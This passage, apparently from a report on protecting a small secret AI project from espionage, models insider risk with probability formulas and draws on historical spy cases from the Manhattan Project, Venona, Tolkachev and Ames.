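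The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same as the team shrinks, which is doubtful. Managers of a team of twenty can pick people they have known for years and vet each one at length, which should lower *p*. But a small secret team is a more attractive target than an ordinary company, which should raise it.

People also influence one another, and the same events influence all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a political crisis that would make 5 per cent of AI researchers willing to spy, and that otherwise none of them would. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of at least one source falls from 10 to 6 per cent in a team of 20, and from 63 to 10 per cent in an organisation of 200. If the crisis came, however, the larger organisation would have about ten sources at once.

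### A service that picks its targets

A company of 2,000 may have only 20 people who understand its most important technique. If it moves those 20 into a separate secret project, the risk calculated with the formula falls from nearly 100 per cent to 10 per cent. Most of that reduction isn't real, because a service that wanted the technique already had little interest in the other 1,980 people, except as a way to reach the 20.

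A small team also lets the service concentrate its effort. A top-priority operation (OC5 on RAND's scale) has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Against a company of 2,000, that is about one intelligence worker for every two employees and up to $500,000 per employee, compared with about 50 workers and up to $50 million per member against a team of 20.

A different calculation is therefore needed for recruitment. Suppose that the service approaches people one at a time. Each person agrees to spy with probability *q*, reports the approach with probability *r*, or refuses and tells nobody. The first report ends the operation. For the service to succeed on its third attempt, for example, the first two people must refuse silently and the third must agree, which has probability (1 − *q* − *r*)² × *q*. Adding up the chances of success on every attempt from the first to the *n*th gives

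*S* = [*q* ÷ (*q* + *r*)] × [1 − (1 − *q* − *r*)ⁿ].

With an illustrative 5 per cent chance that each person agrees, the service's chance of getting a source before the first report is:

| People it can approach | 30% report | 5% report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.6% | 20% |
| 20 | 14.3% | 44% |
| 200 | 14.3% | 50% |

When 30 per cent of people report, the size of the team hardly matters. People are then six times as likely to report as to agree, so a report will probably end the operation long before the service runs out of people to ask. When only 5 per cent report, cutting the team from 200 people to 20 lowers the service's chance of success by 6 percentage points, while raising the reporting rate to 30 per cent in the team of 20 lowers it by 30 points. Size does matter when reporting is rare and the team is tiny. With 5 per cent reporting, cutting the team from 20 people to five lowers the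 chance from 44 to 20 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the project's security. A single report might not end an operation, particularly if the project doesn't realise which country was behind the approach, and the service could try again a year later under another cover. The service would also spend months looking for the person most likely to agree, rather than approaching people in random order, and a large team gives it more people to choose from. If one researcher in 200 would agree readily, a team of 20 has a 10 per cent chance of including one and a team of 200 has a 63 per cent chance, by the headcount formula. Team size therefore matters more when the service is good at spotting and assessing people.

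Team size also matters more for volunteers, the largest group of known spies. Nobody has to approach a volunteer, so there is no approach to report. The headcount formula therefore estimates the risk from volunteers better, and a small team has a real advantage.

### Would colleagues speak up?

A project can catch an insider who volunteers to spy, or who agrees to when recruited, if colleagues notice something wrong and report it. But the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2021) states that in most cases co-workers admit they noticed suspicious or questionable activity but did not report it. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* attributes most failures to prevent or detect insider incidents to human behaviour, such as delay in reporting a colleague, rather than to weak technology.

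Convicted spies have described the same problem. In Project Slammer, American intelligence agencies interviewed people imprisoned for espionage, who talked about clues their co-workers and supervisors could have noticed. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's, 1994) printed part of a report on the interviews. A former counterintelligence official had leaked the report because he felt the CIA and other agencies were ignoring its lessons.

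A weakness of this evidence is that everyone involved was looking back. Once people know that a colleague was a spy, they remember the late nights and odd questions, but they have no reason to remember the same behaviour in loyal colleagues. DCSA's warning signs include working unusual hours, insisting on working in private, and requesting information that the job does not require. In a small AI team, many people may work unusual hours, and almost everyone may have a good reason to ask about any part of the project. The signs would then be nearly useless for telling a spy from an enthusiastic researcher.

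One response is to rely less on staff's judgement about what to report. *Personnel Security* (ODNI), a web page from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, warns that people who have to make a judgement call often hesitate or report nothing. It gives a short list of serious behaviours that staff should report immediately, without having to speculate about what the behaviours mean.

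A list does not remove the personal consequences of reporting a friend. An employee of a large company can report somebody in another department and remain anonymous. On a team of twenty, everyone might guess who made the report, and the two people may have to keep working together if the report turns out to be wrong. Close colleagues are more likely to notice that something has changed, but they are also more likely to accept an innocent explanation. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so a small team should not assume that it has the 30 per cent reporting rate just because its members know each other well.

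### False alarms in a team of thirty

If colleagues do not speak up, the project can test everybody. The best-known test is the polygraph, or lie detector, which measures heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the scientific evidence and used a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, ten of them spies, to illustrate the problem with testing everybody. The last column below follows from its figures.

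| Setting of the test | Spies who fail, out of 10 | Loyal staff who fail, out of 9,990 | Chance that somebody who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 5% |

On the sensitive setting, the test catches most of the spies but also flags 16 per cent of the loyal staff. It flags very few loyal staff on the strict setting, but misses eight spies. The National Research Council concluded that this choice was unacceptable for screening US Department of Energy employees, and that the test was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on.

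A team of thirty can make much better use of the sensitive setting, because only about five people (16 per cent) would fail. If each investigation takes one investigator a month (an invented figure), investigating those five would take five months, while investigating the 1,606 people who fail in the larger workforce would take 134 years.

The test is no more accurate in a small team. If one person in 1,000 is a spy, somebody who fails still has only about a 1-in-200 chance of being one, so the security staff would nearly always be investigating five innocent people. If they already knew, perhaps from a defector, that one of the thirty was a spy, the chance that a person who failed was the spy would rise to about 1 in 7.

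If the project also takes the five people off sensitive work while it investigates them, it loses a sixth of its team, and some of them may be the only people who can do their jobs. The National Research Council recommended using a failed polygraph test only as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It added that doctors can usually follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that no such test exists to follow the polygraph. An investigation could easily end without either finding a spy or clearing the employee.

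Real polygraphs are probably worse than the hypothetical one. The 57 studies behind the accuracy estimates all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the subject lied about something recent and definite, but screening has to use vague questions about a whole career. People can also learn to control the responses a polygraph measures, and the National Research Council was particularly worried that people who pose major security threats would have the motive and resources to do so. A state-trained agent on the team might be better prepared for the test than any of the loyal researchers.

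The polygraph may still deter some people from spying and lead others to confess, if they believe it works. But managers who trust it too much may relax their other precautions, and would be strongly tempted to in a team of thirty where everybody has passed.

Some other methods of detection work less well in a small team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures for ISL3 include software that looks for unusual behaviour on the network. A company with a hundred engineers doing similar work can easily see if one of them downloads ten times as much as the rest, but on a team of twenty there may be nobody with a comparable job. ISL4 adds compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that whoever takes over the work can spot irregularities. Both are difficult if nobody else knows how to do the work.

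Once a secret has leaked, however, a small team has far fewer suspects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps" (deliberate misinformation) and individual markings on each person's copy of a document. Five documents, each in two versions, are enough to tell 32 people apart, because each person can receive a different combination (2⁵ = 32). Twelve documents would do the same for 4,096 people, so a small team's advantage over a large organisation is less than the difference in size suggests. In either case, the project first has to see the copy that reached the foreign service, which may require a source of its own.

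### One source who knows nearly everything

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one knowledgeable employee can be enough for someone to steal an insight. On a small team that doesn't compartmentalise its work, that employee may be able to pass on the whole project, whereas a larger organisation can use compartments to limit the loss.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a source, as before. Suppose also that the secrets are divided equally among the compartments, and that a source passes on everything in their own compartment.

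| Arrangement | Chance of losing something | Average share lost | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, no compartments | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 people, five compartments of 4 | 10% | 2% | almost zero |
| 2,000 people, 100 compartments of 20 | nearly 100% | 10% | almost zero |
| 2,000 people, no compartments | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The average loss depends on how many people know each secret, not on how many people work for the project. The undivided team of 20 and the divided organisation of 2,000 both lose an average of 10 per cent of their secrets. The small team has a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, whereas the large organisation is almost certain to lose about a tenth.

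Whether a large organisation or a small team is safer depends on how useful some of the project's techniques are without the rest. If each technique is useful on its own, the large organisation gives its rival a steady supply of them. If the techniques are only useful together, a tenth of them may be worth very little, and the large organisation is much safer than the small team.

Compartments also force a service to repeat its most dangerous step, recruiting a source. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that, at the strictest level, an attacker would need a separate operation against each compartment, so the cost would rise with the number of compartments. Suppose a service needs sources in three compartments of 20 people, and a report from any of them would end the operation. With the same recruitment figures as before, its chance of success is 0.143³, or 0.3 per cent, when 30 per cent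 of people report. If it needed only one source who knew everything, its chance would be 14 per cent. When only 5 per cent report, the chances are 8 per cent for three sources and 44 per cent for one.

A team of twenty in five compartments looks best in the table, but it may be unable to do the research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher who selects training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL3, she receives a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe, and the system records the transfer. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Administrators who cannot read the technical content pass on her request, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and it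 reaches her on a physical storage device.

A company with thousands of staff could run such a system, though slowly. It is hard to imagine a team of twenty doing so. The researcher would probably recognize who wrote the recipe from that person's previous work, and the team might have no spare researchers to write summaries or administrators to carry requests. In a compartment of four, each person would also have very few colleagues to check their ideas.

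A team can still restrict some secrets without dividing up everything. Twenty people might know the general design while only four know the details of one especially valuable technique. On the same assumptions, this would lower the average loss for that technique from 10 to 2 per cent without requiring the other sixteen to work in isolation from each other.

### Public leaks and secret sources

The risk grows with time as well as headcount. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a source in a given year, a team of 20 working for ten years has the same 63 per cent risk as a team of 200 working for one.

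Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used similar reasoning to estimate how long a group can keep a secret from the public. He wanted to test claims such as the supposed faking of the moon landings. If *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* per year of exposing it, by accident or on purpose, his formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]).

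The part in square brackets is the headcount formula with a yearly value of *p*. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. For each, he estimated how many people could have known and how long the secret lasted, then assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out.

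| Secret | People, by Grimes's estimate | Years until exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value, to favour the conspirators. At that value, keeping the risk of exposure below 5 per cent limits a group to about 2,500 members for a secret lasting five years, or about 250 for one lasting fifty. For a team of thirty, the same formula gives a five-year risk of 0.06 per cent, or 3.6 per cent with the FBI value. A project of 3,000 would have a risk of 6 per cent with the lowest value and 93 per cent with the highest, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of *p*.

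Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, gives good reasons to distrust that estimate. Grimes based it on three very different cases, all of which had become public. Nobody can count the secrets that never did, so *p* could be too high. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his other assumptions more than offset it. One was that all National Security Agency staff could have exposed PRISM, although far fewer probably knew about it. If only 300 did (an invented figure), *p* would be a hundred times higher, and the five-year risk for a team of thirty would be about 6 per cent instead of 0.06 per cent.

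Grimes also assumed that any leak from a member would destroy the secret. But Hagen points out that rumours and even confessions often fail to persuade the public, and that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they achieve their purpose. An AI project might need to stay hidden for only two years, until its system was ready.

*Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixes an error in the equations for groups whose size changes, but doesn't affect the results for groups of constant size. Under the corrected equations, the chance of exposure never falls, whereas the original version allowed it to fall as members died. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends the formula to groups that grow, which better fits a project whose former staff still know its secrets.

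These calculations estimate the risk of public exposure, not the risk of espionage. A whistleblower wants people to know what the project is doing, usually because they believe it is wrong, whereas a foreign service's source has other motives and needs the betrayal to stay hidden. Grimes's data would be the same even if somebody at the National Security Agency had secretly passed details of PRISM to a foreign service for years.

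A long period without leaks is weak evidence that a project has no spy. It may show that the staff are discreet, and it helps keep the project's existence from foreign governments that do not already know about it. But an intelligence service with a good source inside the team would also want to avoid leaks. Publicity could lead to an investigation that exposed the source, and would give other countries some of what the service had obtained for itself.

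## How did Soviet intelligence get inside the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme, kept its purpose from the American public until August 1945. By then, the Soviet Union had at least five sources inside it. Four worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, and the fifth worked at plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio. The project was enormous, but few of its workers understood the bomb, and it relied on vetting and compartmentalisation to protect what those few knew.

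### Half a million workers and one laboratory

Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates the total at about 485,000 up to August 1945, nearly four times the project's peak workforce. Most knew little that would have been useful to a spy. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, many learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

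Los Alamos had only a few thousand workers, so its four known Soviet sources were roughly one person in a thousand, the lower of the two rates used earlier to illustrate the headcount formula. Across the whole project, five sources among 485,000 people is about one in 100,000. Both counts are minimums, because historians have named other Soviet sources elsewhere in the project and some codenames remain unidentified. Still, the project-wide average would have badly understated the danger at the laboratory.

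*Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), a history from Los Alamos itself, explains that the laboratory gave technicians and other support workers only the information they needed for their tasks, but gave scientific staff much broader access. Scientists also attended meetings that brought several divisions together. Safes could stay open during working hours as long as someone authorized to see the contents was watching them.

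The scientists needed this freedom because the parts of the bomb they were designing all affected one another. An implosion bomb uses a shell of explosive to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. Specialists in the explosives, the metal, the electronics that fired the detonators and the theory of how the ball would collapse would have taken much longer to find their mistakes if they had worked in isolation. But the same freedom meant that a disloyal scientist could learn about almost everything.

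### The physicists: Fuchs and Hall

Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933 and studied physics there. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls was leading atomic research at Birmingham University and wanted to hire him, because most competent theorists already had important war work. Officials told Peierls not to let Fuchs know what the research was for. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be no use unless he knew exactly what the team was trying to do (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*).

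The officials gave way and cleared Fuchs despite concerns at MI5, the British security service, and Peierls vouched for him (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*). The police had an old report from a German consulate that Fuchs was a communist, but they discounted it because it came from the Gestapo. During the war, Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. Fuchs started work in May 1941. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on a historical research blog, his formal clearance took several more months.

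Secrecy may have made the vetting worse. According to the New Statesman (2019), one explanation is that the officials who checked Fuchs did not know how important his role was. If they had known about the bomb, they would have had more reason to investigate him thoroughly.

Fuchs was already a Soviet source when he went to America with the British team in 1943, and the Americans relied on his British clearance. A Soviet secret police file dates his recruitment to August 1941 and attributes it to another person's recommendation, while The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942 and describes him as a volunteer. The two accounts of how he started may differ mostly in wording, since he offered his services through a fellow German communist.

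Fuchs was an exceptionally good source. He had helped design the Oak Ridge plant that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, and at Los Alamos he was among the few who came to understand implosion thoroughly. Carr considers him almost unique among the senior researchers in knowing how to both design the weapon and produce the material for it. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* lists some of what he gave his Soviet contacts, including the size of the explosive shell, the approximate amount of plutonium, and the need for an initiator, a device that starts the chain reaction at the right moment. On another occasion he handed over 13 papers and a report of 35 to 40 pages on separating uranium by diffusion.

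Britain had another chance to catch Fuchs after the war, when he worked at Harwell, its atomic research centre. The security officer there, Henry Arnold, became suspicious in late 1946, and MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947. It found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet handlers. In November 1947, just 16 days after the date of a British official's request, the US Atomic Energy Commission cleared him for a visit. The FBI later found no record that the commission had asked it to check his name.

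Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to help. He thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that other powers could not blackmail it. Hall and Fuchs separately gave Moscow accounts of the implosion design, which helped Soviet scientists check each account against the other.

Hall was a communist who had been a labour organiser at college, so a careful enquiry there might have raised doubts about him. But the project could not easily have excluded everybody with similar politics. Smithsonian magazine's *George Koval* quotes a retired Pentagon official as saying that people such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, "had all sorts of questionable connections". A strict rule might have kept out Oppenheimer as well as Hall.

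### The soldiers: Greenglass and Seborer

David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer came to Los Alamos through the US Army, which sent technically trained soldiers to fill specialist jobs there. Greenglass was a machinist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, already ran a group of Soviet sources. Rosenberg recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth. Greenglass made models of the explosive lenses, the charges that focused the blast inwards, and gave the Soviets a sample of part of the triggering mechanism.

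Seborer, an electrical technician, also had family ties to Soviet intelligence. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) traces his recruitment to Isidore "Gibby" Needleman, a lawyer for the Soviet trade agency in New York and a university friend of Seborer's brother Max. All five Seborer children were drawn to communism, and three of the brothers belonged to the same Soviet group. On Needleman's advice, Max never formally joined the Communist Party, so a search of its membership lists would have missed him.

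Nobody knows exactly what Seborer passed on. Needleman claimed it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but KGB headquarters wrote in 1947 that the group "had hardly been used for work". Klehr and Haynes suggest the group may have worked earlier for the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, which would reconcile the two statements. Carr, who had access to the laboratory's records, makes a strong case against the *New York Times*'s 2020 argument that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Seborer worked mainly on the circuit that fired the detonators and on test measurements, and would have known nothing about how to enrich uranium or produce plutonium.

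A check on relatives could have caught both soldiers, and a similar check nearly caught Seborer several years too late. In August 1949, while he was working on sonar for the US Navy, his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk because of his communist associations. A loyalty board overturned the recommendation and asked for more investigation, and in April 1950 the laboratory let him stay. He left the country with his brother Stuart in July 1951. The FBI first heard that they might be spies in 1954, when Needleman confided in a friend who was secretly an FBI informant.

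Compartmentalization at Los Alamos seems to have worked fairly well against both men. Carr judges that their information was limited in scope and roughly equal in value, and calls Seborer's "merely supplemental" compared with what Fuchs supplied.

### The Soviet officer: Koval

George Koval also had a technician's job, but his let him cross compartments. As a health physics officer at Oak Ridge, he measured radiation throughout the site, which required top-secret clearance and access to nearly every building. In June 1945 the Army moved him to Dayton, where he did the same job in the laboratory that produced polonium for the bomb's initiator. A small AI project might have similar staff, such as an engineer who maintains every team's computers or an inspector who checks every room.

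Koval was also the only trained Soviet intelligence officer among the five. He was born in Iowa in 1913, emigrated to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932 and earned a chemistry degree in Moscow. The GRU sent him back to America in 1940. He told colleagues that he was a New Yorker, an only child and an orphan.

The GRU wanted him to investigate chemical weapons and did not plan his arrival at Oak Ridge. His handlers feared that military service would interfere with his work, but the US Army drafted him in 1943. The Army noticed his ability, sent him to study electrical engineering, and assigned him to the atomic project in 1944. He was therefore only partly a placed agent, because Soviet intelligence got him into the country but did not arrange his assignment to the project.

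Investigators could have stopped Koval just by checking his life story. He used his real name, but his account of his life left out the eight years he had spent in the Soviet Union. Neighbours in Sioux City remembered him as an outspoken young communist, but they only told the FBI this in the 1950s. Smithsonian magazine gives several reasons why nobody checked earlier: counterintelligence officers were looking for German agents, the project needed talent, and General Leslie Groves, who ran it, did not trust the FBI to investigate the scientists and preferred the Army's own officers. Koval's biographer, in The Times of Israel's *'He was Red Army-trained and had full US security clearance'*, adds that his Midwestern background helped him blend in.

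| Source | How he entered Soviet service | When investigators identified or suspected him | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | volunteered through a fellow communist | 1949 | 1950 |
| Hall | volunteered in person | by 1951 | 1995 |
| Greenglass | recruited by relatives | 1950 | 1950 |
| Seborer | recruited through a family friend | 1954–55 | 2019 |
| Koval | trained as a GRU officer | mid-1950s | 2007 |

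### Old telegrams and late discoveries

American codebreakers uncovered Fuchs and Hall by reading old Soviet telegrams. The US Army began this work, later codenamed Venona, in February 1943. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, Soviet clerks replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a "one-time pad", of which only the sender and receiver had copies. This encryption is unbreakable if nobody uses a page of the pad twice, but the Soviet office that manufactured the pads apparently reused some pages.

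If two code numbers, *m*₁ and *m*₂, have had the same random number *k* added to them, an analyst can subtract one result from the other:

(*m*₁ + *k*) − (*m*₂ + *k*) = *m*₁ − *m*₂.

The random number disappears, but the analyst still has to work out what the code numbers mean. This took years because the Americans had no copy of the codebook for the main wartime messages. On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the principal translator, read a two-year-old telegram that listed leading scientists on the Manhattan Project.

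Fuchs appeared in the telegrams under the codenames REST and CHARLES. Analysts deciphered the relevant messages between 1947 and 1949, and investigators identified him in the summer of 1949, about five years after some of the spying the messages described. MI5 tapped the telephones of its main suspects, Fuchs and Peierls. Fuchs confessed after a series of interviews, and on 1 March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison (British government historians, *What's the Context?*, 2020).

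Fuchs's confession soon exposed other people. Three months after his arrest, the FBI arrested his courier, Harry Gold. Gold led it to Greenglass in June, and Julius Rosenberg was in custody by July. Hall was never prosecuted, although a Soviet telegram had given his real name before his handlers chose a codename. He did not confess when questioned, and the American government did not want to reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages.

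Venona could identify only people whom Soviet officers had discussed in readable telegrams. Codebreakers eventually read at least part of 49 per cent of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They never deciphered the message about Seborer's group. American investigators might have learned nothing about Seborer's spying without the informant, and they had to limit their enquiries to avoid exposing their source.

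Soviet intelligence also penetrated Venona. Bill Weisband, a Soviet agent, worked in the codebreakers' Russian section from 1945 until his arrest in 1950, and Kim Philby regularly received summaries of the translations while posted to Washington. The Soviet Union could learn from the two men that the Americans were reading its old telegrams, but it could not get the telegrams back.

### How much time did the Soviet Union save?

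The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, on 29 August 1949, the same summer that investigators identified Fuchs. The historian David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. This implies that spying saved it roughly two to three years. That figure is an informed judgement, because nobody can test how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies.

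Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the saving was so large. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that Soviet scientists laboriously checked and adapted what the spies supplied, and he leaves open whether the material saved any time at all. The scientists had good reason to be careful. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who later oversaw the bomb programme, suspected that early reports about British and American research were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Soviet physicists had also noticed that Western papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, but they could not learn from this how to build a bomb.

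Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, so the stolen material probably saved the Soviets some time. It also reduced the risk of choosing a design that failed. Even Gordin accepts that the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty", which mattered a great deal to scientists who feared execution if the first test failed.

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed uranium. Britain and America had tried to buy up the world's best ore, and the poorer ore available to the Soviets made it slow and expensive to enrich enough uranium for a simpler type of bomb. The same ore was adequate for making plutonium, but the Soviets still had to mine it and build the reactors.

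A country that develops its bomb design while producing its fissile material can't build a bomb until both are ready. Suppose, using invented dates, that espionage brought the finished design forward from 1951 to 1947, but the plutonium would not be ready until 1949 in either case. The bomb would then arrive two years earlier, not four. The actual time saved is harder to calculate because the spies also passed on information about production.

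Soviet engineers also learned from the Smyth Report, a detailed official account of the project that the American government published within a week of Hiroshima. The report left out many important details, but the engineers used it as a general guide and a list of problems to solve. Spies filled some of the gaps, so it is hard to credit the time saved to either source alone.

Dividing the credit among the spies is also difficult. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior Soviet bomb scientists, wrote after the Cold War that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs. The Russian Defence Ministry's newspaper claimed in 2007 that the initiator in the first Soviet bomb followed a "recipe" from Koval. But it made the claim when Russia gave Koval a posthumous medal, and Russian accounts of atomic espionage have misled people before. Klehr and Haynes conclude that KGB officers invented a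 spy called Perseus in their memoirs to protect Hall, who was still alive.

### An ally with sympathisers

Nobody has found a comparable German penetration of the Manhattan Project. This is fairly good evidence that there was none, because the Allies captured many German government records in 1945 and a successful atomic source would probably have shown up in them. Germany had also lost an important spy network in America after William Sebold exposed it to the FBI. Few of the project's scientists wanted Germany to win, least of all the refugees.

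The Manhattan Project apparently kept out Germany but failed to keep out the Soviet Union, which had unusual advantages. Communism attracted many educated people in the 1930s and 1940s, and people who helped Moscow before 1945 could believe they were helping an ally. Today, a state that researchers saw as hostile and unappealing would probably get fewer volunteers from an AI project, although it might still find people who wanted money or had strong ties to that state.

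The alliance also made American officials reluctant to act on what they knew. Investigators saw Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, meeting Clarence Hiskey, a project scientist in Chicago, and in 1944 they secretly searched Adams's apartment and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, officials held back from making arrests because they feared that a trial would publicise the bomb and damage relations with the Soviet Union, and they doubted that they could win a case based on break-ins and warrantless searches. Adams escaped abroad. Prosecuting a spy in a secret AI project could likewise reveal that the project existed.

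The size of the workforce also helped the Soviet Union. The Army needed so many technicians that it sent Greenglass, Seborer and Koval to secret sites without discovering their Soviet connections. A team of thirty that chose each member individually would probably have kept such people out, but it might well have included Fuchs. Peierls picked Fuchs for a small team because he already knew and respected Fuchs's work, then took him in as a lodger.

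## What happened at other closely guarded programmes?

Los Alamos had thousands of workers and lost its secrets to an ally while guarding mainly against Germany. A Soviet radar institute in the 1970s and the CIA's Soviet division in the 1980s did not have these handicaps. Both knew who their main opponent was and restricted their best secrets to vetted staff, yet each suffered enormous losses because a single insider volunteered to spy for the other side.

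### The engineer the CIA kept turning away

In January 1977 a middle-aged Russian approached a car at a Moscow petrol station, asked the driver in English whether he was American, and left a note on the seat. The driver happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. Royden, a senior CIA officer, tells the story from the agency's files in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003), which appeared in the CIA's own journal.

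The Russian was Adolf Tolkachev, who designed radar for military aircraft. CIA headquarters refused to answer him because he might be a "dangle", a false volunteer controlled by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The CIA ignored two more notes in February. In May he banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him. In December Tolkachev got a letter to the embassy with two typed pages about an aircraft's electronics. Headquarters still said no, partly because the Soviets had just expelled an American official. The sample was also interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, so the KGB might have been willing to give it away to make a dangle convincing.

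Headquarters relented partly because of lucky timing. In February 1978 the Pentagon asked for intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics, and Tolkachev soon approached the chief again with more on that subject. On 1 March he handed over 11 pages and his name, and said he would give up if nobody replied. A CIA officer telephoned four days later, but did not meet him until New Year's Day 1979.

An AI researcher could prove that a stolen technique works, but Tolkachev's experience suggests that this might not be enough, because a foreign intelligence service can't tell from a genuine secret whether it is safe to meet the person offering it.

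Tolkachev had a top secret clearance, although the Soviet authorities had executed his mother-in-law in 1938 and held his father-in-law in a labour camp for years. He said their treatment was a key reason he spied. The institute's vetters either missed or disregarded this history. Many Soviet families had suffered in similar ways, so a strict rule against clearing their members would have excluded a lot of engineers.

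Tolkachev shared an open office with 24 people, which made it difficult to photograph documents there. Instead, he borrowed them from the institute's library, took them home under his coat at lunchtime, and photographed them with an ordinary camera clamped to a chair. In December 1979 the library began keeping the building pass of anyone who borrowed a secret document, so he could no longer leave with one. The institute dropped the rule two months later because the women on its staff needed their passes to go shopping at lunchtime. In June 1980 he made his largest delivery, almost 200 rolls of film.

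The institute brought the rule back in 1981. The CIA forged a pass for him, but the institute soon changed the design. Over the next two years, he often delivered only a dozen or so rolls at a time. This routine control on documents hindered him much more than the vetting had, although it never stopped him completely.

American military officials said in 1979 that Tolkachev's material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". The next year, the CIA estimated in a memorandum that the material would stay valuable for eight to ten years even if the Soviets discovered the spying, because they would need that long to replace the compromised technology. The military used Tolkachev's material and the CIA employed him, so both had reason to be enthusiastic. But the US Air Force also reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package because of what he supplied, which is better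 evidence of its value than these estimates. Much of the material helped the Americans to defeat Soviet equipment, and would have lost that use once the Soviets replaced the equipment.

Soviet security came close to finding Tolkachev in April 1983, when it asked for a list of everyone with access to information about a fighter's target-recognition system. He had given the CIA details of the system a month earlier. He burned what he could of his spying equipment and began carrying a poison pill, but the investigation did not identify him.

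A leak from the CIA led to Tolkachev's death. Edward Lee Howard had learned about him while training for a CIA post in Moscow. The agency dismissed Howard in 1983, and he later went to the KGB. On 13 June 1985 the KGB ambushed the CIA officer who had come to meet Tolkachev, and the Soviet Union executed Tolkachev the following year.

### The guard who was the spy

Even without Howard's betrayal, Tolkachev would probably not have survived much longer, because Aldrich Ames also gave his name to the KGB. Ames had become head of the CIA's Soviet counterintelligence branch in 1983. His job included checking whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had betrayed them, so he could see every CIA operation that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

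The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) describes how Ames, a CIA officer, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union. He had debts from a divorce, and in April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with an envelope offering information for $50,000. He already had permission to meet a Soviet diplomat, supposedly to assess the diplomat as a possible source, so his visits had an innocent explanation. In June he handed over documents identifying more than ten important CIA and FBI sources. The CIA no longer searched employees' packages when they left, so he carried out several pounds of documents in plastic bags.

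Ames later said that he named these people partly to protect himself, since they were best placed to learn about him and warn the CIA. A spy inside a project's security staff could likewise protect himself by steering investigations away from him.

The CIA had some warning about Ames. In 1984 its counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a Colombian citizen. A senior official accepted the recommendation, but the Senate committee found no record that anybody acted on it. His managers also knew at least something about his heavy drinking, but other officers drank too. Investigators looking for a spy in a different CIA office reported that it had "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

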